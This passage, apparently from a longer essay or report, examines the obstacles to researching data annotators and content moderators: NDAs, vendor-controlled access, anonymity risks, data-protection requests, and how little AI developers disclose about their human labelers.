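Researchers also sign nondisclosure agreements. The firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia required one before fieldwork began, so *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* doesn't name their clients. The paper describes how annotators learned to agree on labels for damaged cars, but it omits the categories because the client considered them a strategic advantage and had the researchers withhold them. The categories might have shown where the client drew the line between minor and severe damage, and whether that line favored drivers or insurers.

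Roberts disguised a company as "MegaTech", which helped protect Max Breen, who had objected to leaving blackface videos online. The pseudonym also means nobody can compare his account with the company's public rules from that time, or ask former members of the policy team why they rejected his argument.

Gaining access also takes a long time. Block and Riesewieck needed about a year to understand how Manila's outsourcing firms were connected. Sana Ahmad's *A risk worth taking* (2018), written early in her doctoral research on Indian moderators, described a lack of access to company policies and workers' testimony. She eventually found moderators to interview.

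The people who commission labels and write policies can be just as hard to reach. For *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), researchers sought practitioners who assess how language models demean social groups. Many declined, citing nondisclosure agreements or other confidentiality concerns. The researchers interviewed only 12, some of whom skipped questions for the same reason. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) draws on workshops with moderation experts, only one of whom was identified as working for a major technology company at the time.

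Some of the missing information may never have existed. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang found that nobody recorded who had made which decision about the data, or by what criteria. The sociologist Antonio Casilli said in Rest of World's *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce* (2025) that people he interviews at big companies sometimes don't know how many workers the company has. Ending nondisclosure agreements would not recover the reason for a correction if the reviewer never wrote it down.

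### Who gets studied

When Miceli and her colleagues asked annotation companies for access, impact sourcing firms "responded most openly". The managers they interviewed in Iraq, Kenya and India all worked for such firms. Sama, whose managers invited Fairwork in, is another. A firm with a social mission can hope for good publicity from a visiting researcher, but an ordinary vendor may see only the risk of upsetting a client.

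This probably distorts the findings. Managers who chose a social mission may worry more than others about the ethics of a client's categories, as Eva did in Sofia, so the fieldwork could exaggerate managers' doubts. Workers recruited because they were poor or displaced may be more reluctant than others to dispute those categories, so the fieldwork could also exaggerate workers' deference.

Eva also proposed the interviewees in Sofia. Annotators who knew that their employer had suggested them had reason to speak well of the firm, even if she had no wish to influence the results.

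Fieldwork in offices also misses people who work at home. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), most data workers get their tasks from online platforms such as Appen and ClickWorker. They have no colleague at the next desk to ask whether a shopper is taking an apple or putting it back.

The largest gap concerns the raters of leading chat models. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce behind ChatGPT and Gemini that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. They may be more confident than refugees in Sofia about telling a client that its rule is wrong, but they may also care less about the rule if rating is only a side job.

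Some recent research has reached workers without going through a vendor. Rahman and Sultana recruited through training centers, a nongovernmental organization and social media during eight months of fieldwork in Bangladesh between May 2024 and August 2025. They interviewed 34 people, 15 of whom had done annotation, and spent almost 60 hours observing training classes. But the classes show what workers learn about getting jobs more than how they judge a sentence for a client.

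Posada's book *Platform Extractivism* (2026) follows Venezuelans who labeled data for platforms during their country's economic collapse and the pandemic. In an interview about the book, *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, Hendrix (2026) notes that similar gig-style terms are now spreading to doctors and lawyers. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, collects accounts from American data workers, including complaints about unclear evaluation metrics and time pressure.

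Through these accounts, outsiders have heard from a wider range of workers. Published research still seems to lack a long observational study of raters choosing between answers for a named leading model. A researcher sitting beside them could see how often they open the guidelines and whether they read both answers to the end.

### Getting evidence without the company's permission

Former workers are the most common source of information about this work. They can describe the training, the scoring and the arguments over rules, and they no longer have that job to lose. But a nondisclosure agreement may still bind them, and they may hope to work for another vendor. They also usually can't produce the posts they judged, so an interviewer has to trust their memory of both the post and the rule.

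Internal documents can prove what a client or vendor wrote. The documents that Perrigo obtained about Sama's work for OpenAI included an employee's question about how to label a story involving rape, but no answer. A leaked guideline is good evidence of the rule writer's values, at least when it was written, but not of whether workers followed it. Leaking is also dangerous when only a small team has seen the document, because the company can quickly narrow down who leaked it.

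Lawsuits make some details public. In court documents seen by AFP, American workers suing Scale AI gave examples of subjects they had to discuss with a chatbot, such as "How to poison a person?" Scale AI declined to comment on the cases but said it always warns workers about sensitive topics and lets them stop. A complaint shows only what the plaintiffs allege. A court can obtain stronger evidence by ordering a company to produce its emails or guidelines. But these cases concern pay, employment status and psychological harm, so the definition of hate speech would come up only if it affected one of those claims. Workers usually have to sue under their own names, which a future employer can look up.

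People can also get information through European data protection law, which lets them ask a company for the personal data it holds about them. Rest of World reports that five members of the African Content Moderators Union made such requests. One of them, Kauna Malgwi, was eligible because Sama has an office in the Netherlands, according to Jessica Pidoux, director of the Swiss nonprofit PersonalData.IO. Sama sent Malgwi some payslips and part of her nondisclosure agreement, but didn't tell her that it had shared her data with Meta. She learned this from Facebook's reply to a separate request.

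That reply was written evidence of a connection between a moderator and a client. Other requests yielded less. Richard Mathenge waited a month for a reply from Teleperformance, a French outsourcing firm. He received very little, and couldn't open some of it. Teleperformance said it had contacted everyone within 14 days and advised them about Kenya's data protection law.

Requests for personal data could reveal far more about moral judgment than they have so far. A moderator's accuracy scores and the corrections to her decisions are arguably her personal data. If a company released them, she could show how often analysts had overruled her on hate speech compared with spam. The company might reply that the records also contain users' posts and confidential rules. Requesters also have to identify themselves, so current workers can't use this method discreetly.

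Raters of chat models may soon learn how far this right extends. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed complaints against Scale AI. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* (2026) describes them as accusing the company of spying on AI trainers. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*, reports that noyb also accuses the company's Outlier platform of not honoring workers' requests for their data.

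Mapping the supply chain puts individual workers at less risk. PersonalData.IO and the union mapped the industry in Africa using company websites and what union members knew from their own jobs. The members' knowledge mattered because vendors change their names and sometimes describe moderation as "call centre services". Some moderators are listed in their contracts as customer service representatives.

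The map covers 17 firms and 43 of Africa's 55 countries, but Pidoux and colleagues had information about clients for only seven of the firms. It therefore shows where people do the work more clearly than it shows whose guidelines they apply. Its staff numbers also need checking, because it lists more than three million employees for one firm, Africashore, and 410,000 for Teleperformance Nigeria. The latter figure is presumably the parent company's worldwide total.

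Workers' inquiries can show what moderators tell one another about a rule. But authors who sign their work give up the anonymity they can offer their interviewees. Pidoux and colleagues, who include union leaders, write that the industry has blacklisted several of the union's spokespeople and that at least three of them lack stable jobs.

### Protecting people who talk

*Motivation, Design, and Ubiquity* (2007), an early discussion of research ethics in computer science, warned that in studies of employees, what is good for the research can conflict with what is good for the employee and for the company. When a vendor lends a researcher its meeting room, the vendor wants a favorable report, the researcher wants to be able to return, and the worker wants to keep her job.

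Asking for the worker's consent doesn't fully solve the problem, because some moderators never received their contracts, and a researcher can't explain the risks of a contract that neither the researcher nor the moderator has seen.

Researchers can at least limit the data they hold. For *Weaving Privacy and Power* (2022), a study of labor organizers in the American technology industry, the team made no audio recordings and kept anonymized transcripts. Both organizers and the university's ethics board reviewed its data policy. Pidoux and colleagues made every survey question optional, which protected respondents but left gaps in the results.

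Moderators are especially hard to keep anonymous in research on moral judgment. To show that a moderator's background affected a decision, a researcher would want to report the moderator's faith, home region and the post being judged. Sama's first team of Tigrinya speakers had eight members, and any of them could probably recognize a colleague described as a devout woman from Mekelle who had argued for deleting a certain post. Leaving out those details would protect the moderator but also remove the evidence that her background made a difference.

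One solution is to report patterns across many workers instead of individual stories. That requires a large sample, which is difficult to get without the vendor's help.

### What AI developers disclose about their labelers

Academic papers on AI could be more open than companies, since researchers often hire crowdworkers themselves. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023) counted how often papers that used crowdworkers disclosed basic facts about them. Hawkins worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, during the study. ICLR and NeurIPS are leading AI conferences, and CHI is a conference on how people use computers.

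| Papers using crowdworkers | Number | Ethics review | Pay | Demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2018–22 | 128 | 5% | 10% | 3% |
| NeurIPS, 2018–21 | 143 | 10% | 24% | 9% |
| AI papers in Springer journals, 2018–21 | 275 | 11% | 22% | 25% |
| CHI, 2022 | 66 | 42% | 74% | 62% |
| Psychology papers in Springer journals, 2021 | 268 | 72% | 65% | 90% |

Part of the gap in demographic reporting is innocent, because psychologists mostly study how participants themselves behave, while AI researchers more often use them to evaluate a model. But even among papers that studied participants' behavior, only 45 percent at NeurIPS reported demographics, compared with 94 percent in psychology. Hawkins and Mittelstadt point out that crowdsourcing platforms can supply this information, so researchers who leave it out do so by choice.

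Asking for a disclosure can make a large difference, but it doesn't always. In 2021, NeurIPS gave authors a checklist that included crowdworkers' pay, and the share of papers disclosing it rose from 12 to 54 percent. The share disclosing demographics, which weren't on the checklist, slipped from 12 to 10 percent. The checklist also included ethics review, where applicable, but disclosure of it barely changed.

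Companies have become less open about the data workers behind their chat models. *Decoding Alignment* examines published documentation for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had given detailed accounts of how they collected human preferences, and those accounts date from 2022 and 2023. OpenAI published nothing more about how it chose its labelers after InstructGPT. Anthropic said in 2024 that several data work platforms hired and managed the workers for Claude 3. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 without disclosing how many annotators made them or where they came from.

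*Decoding Alignment* suggests that companies may now have little new to report about human feedback, may be focusing on other abilities, or may rely more on AI feedback. These are plausible reasons for shorter descriptions, but they don't explain why a company that still uses human raters couldn't add two sentences about who those raters are.

The statements companies gave AFP in 2025 were about how vendors should treat workers. Anthropic said it required pay of at least $16 an hour and rules on wellbeing for people who handle sensitive content. OpenAI said it had strict rules for subcontractors on safety, fair pay and discrimination. Google said GlobalLogic was responsible for its workers' employment conditions, though Google imposes a code of conduct and carries out audits. Microsoft and Meta declined to discuss their relationships with Scale AI, in which Meta had recently invested $14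 billion. These answers were relevant to Rojas's questions about working conditions, but nobody could tell from them whose idea of harm a model had learned.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) sets a more useful standard. It asks developers what instructions they give for their five largest sources of new human-generated data. It also asks how they pay the workers, where those workers are and what protections they have. Companies could answer these questions without identifying individual raters.

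### Are the reasons for secrecy good ones?

One argument for keeping guidelines secret is that people who know a rule can get around it, as AllDone's sellers did by spelling out their phone numbers. A platform therefore has good reason to hide the exact list of words that triggers a review. It has less reason to hide whether its definition of hate speech covers people from a particular region, because users can't follow a rule they don't know about.

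Users' privacy is a stronger argument for nondisclosure agreements, since moderators see messages and pictures that users never meant them to see. An agreement should stop a moderator from passing these on, but it could still let her name her employer or tell her husband that her job upsets her.

Sana Ahmad lists other reasons social media companies have given for secrecy, including protecting moderators' identities, guarding technology and avoiding further liability. Protecting identities is a reason for a company not to publish moderators' names, but a moderator who wants to speak publicly can decide for herself whether to accept the danger. Avoiding liability mainly benefits the company. Riesewieck suspects that platforms also don't want users to know how much depends on a moderator's interpretation.

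Protecting trade secrets is a stronger reason for secrecy, because the client in the car project had presumably spent money developing its categories and a competitor could have copied them. But OpenAI published InstructGPT's final labeling instructions and remained a leading developer, so a company can survive making its guidelines public.

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang propose that clients keep a record of their instructions and of how they resolved ambiguous cases. A client worried about competitors could show the record to independent researchers under an agreement that protected trade secrets but let them publish criticism. In the car project, researchers could then have reported whether the severity scale favored insurers, even if they couldn't print the scale.
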